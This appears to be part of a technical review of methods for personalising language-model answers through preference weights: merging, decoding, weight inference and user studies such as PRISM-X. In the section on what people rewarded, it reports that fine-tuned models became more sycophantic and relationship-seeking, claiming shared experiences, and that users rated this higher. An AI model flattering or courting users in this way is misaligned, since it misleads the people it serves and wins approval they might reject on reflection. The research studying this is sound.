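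### Memory and running cost

Merging models and combining their predictions during decoding both need one training run per objective, but only a merged model then takes as little compute to run as a single policy. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that decoding runs every policy for every token. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.12 seconds per token for decoding and 0.05 for a single retrained model. At those rates, a 300-token answer takes 36 seconds with decoding and 15 with the retrained model.

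Memory grows in the same way. At two bytes per parameter, three separate 8-billion-parameter policies need about 48 gigabytes and one merged model needs 16. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing each policy as a small adapter on one shared base model. They also suggest training small policies and using the changes in their predictions to steer a large model, so that only one large model has to run.

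Merging loses some of its advantage when many people use different preference weights at once, because each setting needs its own merged parameters. Combining predictions during decoding uses the same few policies for everybody and changes only the exponents. Merging is probably better for a service with a handful of presets, but a service with a free slider and thousands of simultaneous users has more reason to consider decoding.

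Merging requires policies with the same architecture and starting point, while combining predictions during decoding works across architectures. Decoding is also unaffected by rearrangements inside a network that leave its predictions unchanged. But the policies have to divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "therapy" as a single token and another splits it in two, their probabilities for the next token aren't comparable. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gets around this by converting both models' predictions into probabilities over strings of bytes.

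A newer method from Lee and colleagues avoids both drawbacks by training a single policy that reads the weights in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training keeps shifting towards the weights on which the current policy does worst. They object that merging and decoding only assemble intermediate trade-offs afterwards and never train for them. Their policy took 8.95 GPU hours to train, less than half as many as any method they compared it with, and it reached the best Pareto front on most of their tasks. Adding an objective later would mean training the policy again, whereas decoding needs only one more specialised policy.

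### MPO: weights from an optimisation

A developer can also use the product to build one policy for everybody. In the section on the worst-off group, the max-min rule needed a new round of reinforcement learning. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that if each group's zero is the best it could get from any policy, the max-min policy is a product of the specialised policies. The method, MPO, only has to find the exponents. They are the λ that minimises the average over prompts of

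log Σ_y π₁(y | x)^λ₁ × π₂(y | x)^λ₂ × …

The sum is 1 when the policies are identical and shrinks as they overlap less. For Ana and Ben, it is smallest at λ = (0.53, 0.47), where its logarithm is −0.66. This policy leaves each of them with an alignment gap of the same size, 0.66.

The algorithm for finding the weights starts with equal values. At each step it takes one prompt, draws 40 answers from the reference model, estimates how the logarithm changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights. The paper's formula divides by the reference model's probabilities, but the printed algorithm omits this division. For Ana and Ben, the printed version would settle at weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so anyone who reimplements it should follow the formula.

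For film reviews, MPO gave positive sentiment a weight of 0.386 and brevity the rest. The researchers also included MPO in the test described earlier, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows each method's win rate against the reference model on its weakest objective, as a percentage of decided comparisons.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
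| Merging with equal weights | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Max-min reinforcement learning | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MPO did best in both columns. With β = 0.5, it improved on the reference model for every objective, but with β = 0.1, its answers were still less helpful than the reference model's.

In that second case, MPO gave humour a weight of almost zero. Wang, Gui and colleagues explain that the harmlessness policy already scored well on the humour reward, so the product didn't need the humour policy. But the GPT judges preferred the reference model's humour to the harmlessness policy's in 53.7% of decided comparisons. They also rated MPO's answers funnier than the reference model's, even though they hadn't done so for either of the two policies that made up nearly all of the product. Either combining the policies has an unexpected effect or the judges are noisy.

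MPO's weights describe how much the policies overlap. No user chose them, so a zero weight for humour doesn't mean that any user considers humour unimportant. If a user supplies weights, MPO skips the optimisation and computes the same product of policies as multi-objective decoding.

### MATO: weights that move during the answer

Luo and colleagues start from the user's weights and then change them before every token. Their method, MATO, needs no specialised policies. It runs one model under several prompts, each asking for a single objective, and calculates a stand-in reward for each token:

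β × log[probability with the objective's instruction / probability without it].

Let R_k be the total of these rewards for objective k over the answer so far. The new weight is

w_k* ∝ w_k × exp(−R_k / τ).

An objective that has received less reward gains weight, and τ controls how far the weights can move. The method then raises each prediction to the power of its new weight and multiplies the results together. It multiplies this product by the prediction from a prompt that lists all the objectives and the user's original weights. Finally, it moves the result further from the unprompted model's prediction in a series of small steps.

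Suppose a user sets the weights to 80% for expertise and 20% for accessibility, and after a few sentences the totals are 3 and 1. The weights become 35% and 65% with τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, and would be 77% and 23% with τ = 10.

With two objectives, the formula implies that

w₁* / w₂* = (w₁ / w₂) × exp(−(R₁ − R₂) / τ).

If the two rewards grow equally fast when the current weights are 50/50, the expertise reward of a user who asked for 80/20 grows faster until it leads by τ × log 4, or 1.39. The current weights are then 50/50 and stay close to that for the rest of the answer, as they would for a user who had asked for 50/50. The 80/20 setting therefore produces a fixed lead, which matters less as the answer gets longer. Only the prompt, which contains the original weights, keeps steering the answer towards what the user asked for.

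One of the paper's examples fits this account. With weights of 0.2 on evidence and 0.8 on implications, the reward for implications soon exceeds the reward for evidence and is still higher at the end.

In the main test, each of 945 queries came with four equally weighted preferences, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. With Qwen3-8B, MATO averaged 4.30, compared with 4.19 for listing the preferences in the prompt. The average for the lowest-scoring preference rose from 3.23 to 3.42. To measure the effect of changing the weights during writing, Luo and colleagues held them fixed in a smaller test with Qwen3-0.6B. The overall average fell from 2.99 to 2.88 and the average for the lowest-scoring preference fell from 1.87 to 1.80, so most of the quality didn't depend on changing the weights.

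Equal weights are the easy case, because a user who asks for them probably wants balance. To test unequal weights, the researchers shifted weight between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and scored the answers with reward models. MATO achieved better trade-offs than the other methods that need no training. Retraining and multi-objective decoding gave smooth, evenly spread trade-offs but generally lower scores.

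They also replaced the running total with a moving average in which earlier tokens count for less and less. An average doesn't grow with the length of the answer, so the weights should stay closer to the user's setting. On 100 queries, this raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88 and the worst-served score from 1.87 to 1.90. Moving the weights less seems to have done no harm, at least on this small sample.

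The stand-in rewards are also a weak basis for overruling a user. Two language models used as judges agreed with the rewards' ranking of the objectives about 70% of the time, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established agreement with human judgements. Comparing totals across objectives also brings back the problem of the zero, because an instruction that changes the model's wording a lot will accumulate reward faster than one that changes it a little.

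MATO also runs several prompts for every token. It took 0.16 seconds per token with two objectives and 0.56 seconds with ten. Running the prompts in parallel reduced the time for ten objectives to 0.15 seconds.

In multi-objective decoding, a weight of 0.8 sets how much one reward counts against another and stays fixed throughout the answer, whereas MATO treats it as a starting value that the system may later adjust. Adjusting it can be useful because people who ask for some humour presumably want to notice it in the answer, and a fixed weight doesn't ensure that. But someone who chose 80/20 because they care little about the second objective didn't ask for balance. A system could keep the feedback and respect that choice by comparing each objective's progress with the share the user requested, instead of pushing the objectives towards equal totals for every user.

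## Setting a user's weights by asking or by inference

Merging, multi-objective decoding and MATO all take preference weights as given. A system can ask the user for these numbers or estimate them from the user's choices between answers.

### What a stated weight commits a user to

Weights specify how much of one objective a user would trade for another. Someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and brevity a weight of 0.3 agrees to give up as much as 2.33 points of brevity (0.7 / 0.3) for one more point of helpfulness. To choose that trade-off deliberately, they have to know what each objective measures, how large a point is on each scale, and which answers the system could write.

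Asking users for their weights is realistic when there are two or three objectives. Shen and colleagues use 29 for summaries of radiology reports, and few people could sensibly divide a total of 1 among 29 qualities. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds that many preferences are hard to put into words, so the objective a user cares about may not be on the list.

Even when the objective is clear, people use the same scale somewhat differently, so a "70" on a weight slider would probably mean different things to different people. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged chatbot answers, participants scored answers from 0 to 100. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a straight line from a reward model's score to each person's ratings. The root-mean-square error was 25.5 points with a single line for everybody and 23.7 with a separate line for each person. Demographics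 did little to predict the differences. Of six traits, only gender was reliably linked to a person's baseline, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation.

The available trade-offs are the hardest part for a user to know in advance. Carla, for example, would have to see answers to learn that a weight of 0.7 on religious comfort would get her the blended one. A developer can help by asking users to choose between answers instead of asking them for a weight. If a user likes two answers equally, and one is 1 point more helpful but 2 points less brief, then w × 1 = (1 − w) × 2, where w is their weight on helpfulness and 1 − w is their weight on brevity. This gives w = 2/3.

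Asking users for their weights still has the advantage of working from the first prompt, and users can change the weights whenever they like. It also records what people say they want, which can differ from the answers they pick. For example, someone who keeps choosing flattering answers may still want a blunt chatbot. The next section covers studies in which people set their own weights with sliders.

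### Shared rewards with a weight vector per user

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) infers the weights, and it infers the objectives too. Bose and colleagues adapt collaborative ranking, which predicts one person's choices partly from other people's. User i's reward for an answer is

wᵢ₁ × R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ × R₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B × R_B(x, y).

All users share the B reward functions, but each user has their own non-negative weights that sum to 1. The latent groups in the earlier section are the special case in which each user puts all their weight on one function.

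The method has two stages:

1. Fit the shared rewards and the weights of all existing users together, so that the Bradley-Terry model gives high probability to the choices they made. The loss averages over each user's comparisons first, so a person with 500 comparisons counts no more than one with 20.
2. For a new user, freeze the shared rewards and fit only the weights, using a few comparisons.

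The second stage needs little data because it estimates only a few weights per user. Suppose a network summarises each answer in 4,096 numbers and the system uses eight shared rewards, each a weighted sum of those numbers. Learning a separate reward for a new user would mean estimating 4,096 weights, but with the shared rewards fixed, only seven need estimating, since the eighth follows from the others.

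Bose and colleagues suggest training one policy per shared reward and then combining the policies by the methods already described. But the learned rewards are unlabeled, so a fitted weight of 0.4 on the third reward isn't useful to a user as a slider setting until someone works out what that reward measures.

### How much a choice reveals

Suppose that in every pair a user sees, the first answer scores 1 higher on helpfulness and 1 lower on brevity. With a weight of w on helpfulness, the gap in weighted reward is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, and the user picks the first answer with probability σ(2w − 1). Near w = 0.5, this probability rises by 0.05 when w rises by 0.1. After n comparisons, the observed share of first answers has a standard error of 0.5 / √n, so the standard error of w is twice that, or

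1 / √n.

With 25 comparisons, the 95% margin is about ±0.4, so a user with an estimate of 0.5 could care mostly about helpfulness or mostly about brevity. If the answers differ by 3 points on each objective instead of 1, the same change in w moves the probability three times as far, and the margin falls to a third.

| Helpfulness gap / brevity gap | Standard error of w near 0.5 | 95% margin, 25 comparisons | Comparisons needed for ±0.1 |
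|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 1 / √n | ±0.39 | about 385 |
| +3 / −3 | 0.33 / √n | ±0.13 | about 43 |
| +3 / +2 | 3.8 / √n | wider than the whole range | about 5,500 |

In the last row, the first answer is better on both objectives, so nearly everyone picks it and the choice reveals very little about their weights. If the first answer were better by the same amount on both, the choice would reveal nothing about them. Ordinary preference data probably contains many pairs like this, because one answer is often simply better.

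These figures assume that the user's consistency is known. If it isn't, w can't be estimated from pairs that all offer the same trade-off, however many there are. With gaps of +1 and −1, a consistent user with w = 0.75 picks the more helpful answer 62% of the time, and so does a user with w = 1 who chooses half as consistently (a temperature of 2). A pair with gaps of +1 and 0 distinguishes them, because the first user picks the more helpful answer 68% of the time and the second picks it 62% of the time. Even when the weights must sum to 1, w can be separated from consistency only if the pairs offer different trade-offs.

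The best pair also depends on the user. For someone with w = 0.9, pairs with gaps of +3 and −3 are easy to choose between, and the standard error is 0.60 / √n instead of 0.33 / √n. Gaps of +0.6 and −5.4 would make that user equally likely to choose either response and return the standard error to 0.33 / √n. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) therefore introduces a method, PReF, that chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers. The paper reports that five answers from a new user are enough to beat a standard reward model.

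### Pulling uncertain weights towards the average

With few comparisons, a personal estimate can be less accurate than the population average. Suppose that weights in a population average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Using 0.5 for everybody then gives a typical error of 0.15, while an estimate from 25 comparisons with gaps of +1 and −1 has a typical error of 0.2. Used on its own, the personal estimate becomes more accurate than the average only after about 45 comparisons.

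Raj uses the standard remedy for each person's rating scale, which is to move the personal estimate towards the population's. The personal estimate keeps a share of

spread² / (spread² + error²),

where the spread is the standard deviation between people. In the example, this share is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.36, so an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.64, and the typical error falls to 0.12. With gaps of +3 and −3, the same 25 comparisons would justify a weight of 0.83. On PRISM, this adjustment reduced the rating error from 23.7 to 23.3 points.

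Shen and colleagues get a similar effect with Bayesian inference. They start from a prior centred on equal weights, update it with the user's choices, and use the mean of the resulting distribution as the merging coefficients. A user who has made no choices gets the equal merge. In their tests, language models made the choices and judged the results. After 100 choices per simulated user, the personal merge beat the equal merge in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories.

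The method also gives uncertainty intervals for the weights. In simulations that followed its own assumptions, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time with 10 or 25 comparisons. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that the estimates are precise, because wide intervals can achieve the same coverage. Before the update, the method also divides the gaps in each pair by the largest one, so a pair with gaps of +3 and −3 counts the same as one with +1 and −1. If people choose more consistently when the difference is large, as the repeated judgements described earlier suggest, this scaling discards useful evidence.

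The simulated users often preferred answers from merges weighted by maximum likelihood, which fits the same model of choice without a prior, even though those weights varied more from one sample of comparisons to another. Perhaps the prior pulled the weights too close to equal, which made the merged models' answers too bland.

### Opposite tastes and the sign of a weight

LoRe's weights can't be negative, which is a problem when users want opposite things. Suppose the only shared reward measures formality, and one user has a weight of 0.9 and another has 0.2. Both users' rewards rise with formality, so they rank every pair of answers the same way, and no allowed weight can represent a user who prefers casual answers.

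LoRe can represent a dislike of formality by learning a second reward that measures casualness. Weights of 0.2 on formality and 0.8 on casualness then amount to −0.6 on formality. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated users with conflicting tastes. With one shared reward, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9% of unseen choices, about chance, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89.0%. With two shared rewards, LoRe reached 88.8%.

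Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) face the same issue with a different method in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They find candidate rewards by looking for the directions in which chosen and rejected answers differ most. This method doesn't determine the sign of each direction, so they note that a developer has to consider both the direction and its reverse.

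Signed weights are harder to interpret individually. A developer can mix the shared rewards into new ones and adjust the weights so that every user's total reward stays the same, which means only the totals have a fixed meaning. Signed weights are also awkward for merging, because negative merging coefficients worked only over a limited range in the experiments described earlier.

### Separating shared taste from personal taste

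Eldagla and colleagues built Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to find out how much of a fitted reward is personal. They write each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is the user's own deviation. The training objective penalises large values of either part. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, so the resulting fall in accuracy measures what the personal terms were worth.

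They first tested the method on data that was certain to contain personal preferences. They created 60 simulated users, each with a few likes and dislikes drawn from ten qualities, and had all of them judge the same pool of 1,200 answers. They used a shared pool because, with separate answers written for each user, a model could score well just by recognising whom an answer was for. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs.

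| Reward used to predict a simulated user's choices | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 48% |
| One fitted reward for everybody | 52% |
| Another user's fitted reward | 58% |
| The user's own fitted reward | 91% |
| The user's true reward | 100% |

The second test used the pairs of answers in PRISM. The researchers picked a direction in the network's representation of the answers, erased users' existing preference along it, and inserted an artificial one that pointed opposite ways for two groups of users. The artificial preference raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, with only 15 pairs per user. RBD can therefore find a strong personal signal in a dataset of PRISM's size.

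The personal terms made almost no difference in predicting people's actual choices in Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. Removing them changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points in a test of 200 English-speaking users with a median of 225 pairs each. Removing the penalty on personal terms didn't help, and neither did keeping only the users with the most data. On PRISM, a user's own reward again did no better than another user's.

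New users gained nothing either. Eldagla and colleagues kept the shared part fixed and fitted a personal term for each of 60 people from Community Alignment who were not in the training data.

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared reward only | With a personal term | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
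| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared reward alone beat the ready-made reward model, which scored 63.8% on these users. An apparent gain from personalisation can therefore come entirely from fitting the population better, and comparing a personal model only with a ready-made one won't reveal this.

### A formatting bug behind LoRe's published accuracies

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code and found two errors, the more serious of which was in the formatting. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the chosen answer by its punctuation. When both answers were formatted alike, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team indicated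 in private correspondence that the bug had affected its published figures.

A figure as high as 98% should probably have raised suspicion anyway. If people were as inconsistent here as in the small study of repeated judgements described earlier, even a perfect model of each person would predict only about 80% of their individual choices.

The bug was in the data preparation code and did not affect LoRe's equations. But LoRe also overfitted badly on the corrected Community Alignment data. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices and 61% of unseen ones, while RBD predicted 72.5% and 67%.

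### What the null result leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues say they haven't ruled out individual preferences. They could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the network represents differently. Even on simulated users, RBD matched only about half to their own taste. The ± 0.0019 describes variation between repeated fits, not between different samples of people.

The network itself is a likely cause. All the experiments used one frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters, which its developers had trained to predict a single shared preference. Such a network may discard the features on which people disagree. The two successful tests don't rule this out. They show that RBD can find artificial tastes that the researchers defined within the network's own representation, but not that the representation contains people's real tastes. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation in values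 in the same dataset, so there were differences for RBD to detect.

Some personal differences also don't affect held-out accuracy. Raj's personal rating scales reduced the error in predicted ratings, but accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3% because stretching or shifting a person's scores doesn't change which answer scores higher.

### Users as distributions

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Its method, VRF, represents a user as a probability distribution over tastes instead of a single point. VRF uses a network to turn each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve, then multiplies the curves, so the result narrows as comparisons accumulate. Each shared reward also has a bell curve, and the closer it is to the user's curve, the larger the user's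 weight on that reward. The weights are again non-negative and sum to 1.

VRF also changes the loss. If μ is the weighted average of the gaps on the shared rewards and s² is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

σ(μ / √(1 + πs² / 8)).

If a user weights two rewards equally, gaps of +3 and +1 average 2, and so do gaps of +5 and −1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry gives a preference probability of 88% in both cases, while VRF gives 84% in the first and 72% in the second, where the rewards disagree. The lower probability makes sense if equal weights mean that the user's taste is unknown, but the formula treats users who firmly want an even balance the same way.

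| Held-out accuracy | One shared reward | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse tastes | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

On PRISM, LoRe scored the same as one shared reward, which agrees with the corrected figure from Eldagla and colleagues. VRF led by 1.7 points, more than the variation between runs. Unlike RBD, VRF retrained the whole underlying 0.6-billion-parameter network, so the network could learn features on which people differ.

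Some of VRF's lead may not come from personalization. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues restored the ordinary loss, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the single shared reward. The new loss may simply make training more robust. Scoring each user with someone else's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations.

The same experiments show that accuracy can drop for new users. On PersonalLLM, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by users it had trained on but only 81.1% by new ones, compared with 90.5% for one shared reward. VRF reached 95.1% for new users. Better prediction also may not lead to better answers. Raj cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which reward models' accuracy on pairs had only a weak rank correlation, between 0.08 and 0.31, with the accuracy of the policies that used them.

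### Personal weights for images

The clearest gains so far are for images. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 631 users from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices between generated images. They compressed about 500 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, into 50 dimensions. Each user's signed weight on a dimension is the sum of a population term and a personal term, as in RBD.

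Personal weights predicted about 77% of held-out choices, compared with about 69.5% for shared weights. The advantage was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 training pairs. With the scoring network frozen, personal weights still predicted 74.7% of choices and shared weights 65.9%, so the advantage didn't depend on retraining that network on users' choices.

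It isn't clear why images work so much better than text. Taste in pictures may be more stable from one prompt to the next, so that someone who likes muted colours in a picture of a castle also likes them in a picture of a cat. The 50 dimensions also come from a list of stylistic attributes, whereas RBD relied on a network trained to judge general quality. The image test may also have been easier. Bai and colleagues held out 50 pairs per user, while Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns. If a prompt or image appears in both the training and test pairs, personal weights could benefit more than shared ones.

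The researchers then used each user's reward to steer an image generator. GPT-5.5 judged the images in place of the users. It wrote a profile of each user from ten of their past choices, then judged which image fitted the profile better. It favored the steered image over the generator's ordinary output in 63.0% of comparisons, and scores for general image quality hardly changed.

### When a varied population helps

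Inferring weights from shared rewards relies on other users' data, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a condition those users must meet. Their weight vectors must together cover every direction in the shared rewards that could change some user's best answer. If they do, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate has bounded regret, where regret is the total reward users lose because the system's top-ranked answer isn't their best one. The learner therefore eventually stops making serious mistakes. If the vectors leave out any of these directions, regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, according to Kang's second theorem.

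Coverage is lacking, for example, if every user weights helpfulness and brevity equally, because their choices then reveal only the sum of the two rewards. A system could overrate an answer's helpfulness by 1 and underrate its brevity by 1, and the errors would go undetected because they cancel in the sum. One more user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is enough to expose them.

This error is harmless for the original users because it cancels in each user's total. It matters when a new user with different weights arrives, a case outside Kang's theorems, which assume a fixed set of users. The second theorem has a further problem. Kang assumes that under every reward in a closed and bounded class, each user's best answer scores higher than the others by at least some fixed margin. Each user's best answer must then be the same under any two rewards that are nearly indistinguishable to all users.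 The assumptions therefore seem to rule out the case in which the condition fails, leaving no cases to which the lower bound applies.

Kang's simulation, with ten varied users, matched the first theorem's prediction, and nearly all the regret came early. As in the example, it is worth a developer checking that existing users differ enough to distinguish the shared rewards from one another before trusting inferred weights for new users.

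### Weights that follow the prompt

All these methods give a user one set of weights for everything, but the same person may want brevity in a recipe and thoroughness in a medical answer. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) predict the weights from the prompt. They argue that users often can't tell how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness for a given question, such as one on a sensitive political topic.

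Training the predictor starts with existing data on which answers people preferred. Every reward model scores each preferred answer. A softmax turns the scores into weights by dividing each score by a temperature, raising e to the result, and scaling the values to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

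The method assumes that a preferred answer scores highly on the qualities that mattered. But the weights depend on each reward model's overall score level, which is arbitrary. If the third reward model scored every answer 1 point higher, the weights would become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 even though people's preferences hadn't changed. The method also ignores the rejected answer, so honesty may get the largest weight even when both answers were equally honest and honesty therefore can't explain the choice.

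The predicted weights still worked well in practice. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with them and another with fixed equal weights, and GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with a reference model's. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the win rate was 47.3% with predicted weights and 41.4% with equal ones. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, it was 63.5% against 44.2%. The accompanying theorem adds little support. As printed, it gives only a lower limit on each method's shortfall from the best policy, and the shortfall can stay large even as that limit shrinks towards zero.

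Both benchmarks measure general quality, not how satisfied particular people are. The predictor has no information about who is asking, so if Ana and Ben both write that they are struggling with a loss, they get the same weights. Liu and colleagues also train a version that takes weights in its prompt, so users with a clear preference can supply their own numbers and the predicted weights serve only as the default.

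## Testing whether users prefer what their weights produce

Weights can come from the user, from past choices or from the prompt, but they are only worth having if the user likes the answers they lead to. Papers on merging and decoding mostly measure something easier. Three different tests often go under the same name:

- The reward test: does the combined policy score well on the user's weighted reward?
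- The control test: does raising the weight on a quality produce more of that quality?
- The preference test: does the user prefer the answers at their own weights to the alternatives?

A policy can pass the reward and control tests and still fail the preference test. Suppose a brevity reward model gives high scores to answers that leave out caveats. A merged policy with a large weight on brevity will score well, and raising that weight will shorten its answers, but a user who wanted short answers with caveats will dislike them.

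The preference test can also give a false pass if the only alternative is a ready-made model, because users may just be choosing the better-trained model.

Most results on merging and decoding come from the reward test. Xie and colleagues ran a control test on Bone Soup. The crowdworkers who rated personalized soups very likely applied assigned preferences instead of their own. No published study seems to have let users set weights for merged or jointly decoded language models and then asked the same users to judge the answers.

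Shen and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they used language models in place of users. They compared merged models made for a "Librarian" persona and a "Literary" persona, keeping only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The Librarian model won 54 of 55 comparisons when the Librarian persona judged and 5 of 49 when the Literary persona did. Among pairs that also matched in reading difficulty, it won 33 of 33 and 3 of 34, respectively. General quality can't explain this reversal, because both judges compared the same two models. However, the matched pairs are a small selection from 500 inputs, and simulated judges may have much stronger preferences than people do.

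### PRISM-X: asking the same people again

The best evidence from real users concerns weights that a system inferred. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to the people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset in 2023. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | How it differs |
|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.1 8B with its developer's ordinary training |
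| Pooled | The base model after DPO on everybody's PRISM ratings |
| Personal | The base model after training on the same ratings, with a learned representation of each user |
| Prompted | An 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt |

The personal model has something like a preference weight vector for each user. It stores a bank of shared components, each a block of ten artificial tokens, and mixes them as

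e_i = V × w_i,

where V is the bank and w_i is user i's weights. The model reads the resulting ten tokens before the user's prompt. Training adjusts the bank, the weights and the language model together. Part of the loss uses each person's own tokens and part uses a generic set, which also serves new users. Unlike the preference weights in a merge, these weights have no named objectives, and users never see or choose them.

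Each participant held conversations on four themes: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening prompt, saw four answers and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. Kirk and colleagues estimated these win rates from the rankings:

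| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| Personal against base | 59% |
| Pooled against base | 58% |
| Personal against pooled | 51% (95% interval 49–53%) |
| Personal against prompted | 65% |
| Pooled against prompted | 64% |
| Prompted against base | 43% |

Training on people's ratings clearly helped, but nearly all of the gain came from pooling them. Eldagla and colleagues' null result for personal reward terms is consistent with this.

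The personal model has a small lead on the finer measures. After the first answer, participants picked it in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model in 28.5%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They also rated it 1.46 points higher out of 100, after a statistical correction for technical errors. The lead in ratings looks fragile, because these errors interrupted the pooled model more often than the others. It shrank to about 0.7 points when Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every trial with an error, and to about 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had encountered one.

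The design also can't show that the remaining lead comes from each person's own weights. The personal and pooled models have different training objectives too, and no participant talked to the personal model with someone else's weights.

The prompted model's poor results are probably weak evidence about current chatbots. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models. The two-year gap seems less of a problem. When participants reread the instructions they had written for an ideal chatbot in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences.

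### What people rewarded

Users preferred the fine-tuned models partly because their answers were longer. The fine-tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. With length held constant, the personal model still beat the base model on all three main measures, while the pooled model's lead over the base model shrank more than the personal model's did. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that personal data helps in ways beyond length, but the evidence is indirect because it compares the personal and pooled models with the base model, not with each other.

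Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree. On a 1-to-10 scale graded by GPT-5.4, sycophancy rose by 0.50 and "relationship-seeking", such as claiming shared experiences, rose by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait. At equal length and with the other traits held constant, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. A user can therefore prefer an answer for reasons they might reject on reflection, and a short blind comparison won't reveal this.

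Asking people whether a model feels personalised also can't replace the preference test, because people seem to assume that an answer they like was made for them. Participants ranked the pooled model as more personalised than the base model 59% of the time, even though it had no information about who was talking to it. In 79.4% of trials, the opening answer they chose as most personalised was also the one they chose as best.

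Participants found it more acceptable for a system to learn about them from their stated preferences and ratings of answers than from passive methods such as reading their chat history or inferring their psychology. The average acceptability scores were 74 and 53 out of 100. People should therefore be fairly open to setting weights, whether or not the weights improve the answers.

### How far simulated users match real ones

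Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, now an old model, playing each participant. Its instructions included the person's demographics and their descriptions of an ideal chatbot and of their own values. The simulated user ranked the four models after reading the person's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers needed a realistic ceiling on agreement. They turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave in the same trial. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

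| Compared with the person's own ranking | τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means ordering 61% of pairs correctly, and 0.11 means about 56%. The human figure comes from two judgements made minutes apart, so it measures agreement between two ways of asking more than stability over time.

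Averaged over all users, the simulations' estimates of the four models' strengths correlated at 0.98 or more with the human estimates. But the correlation rests on only four points, and two of the gaps between them were large, which makes a high value easier to get. The simulated users who read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the human result on the comparison that matters most for personalisation. A simulation can therefore identify the better training method for a population while barely predicting what any one member wants.

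Some of the errors are easy to reduce. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions first between 23% and 29% of the time, but the simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model in their prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring a particular model, but the bias still adds a lot of noise.

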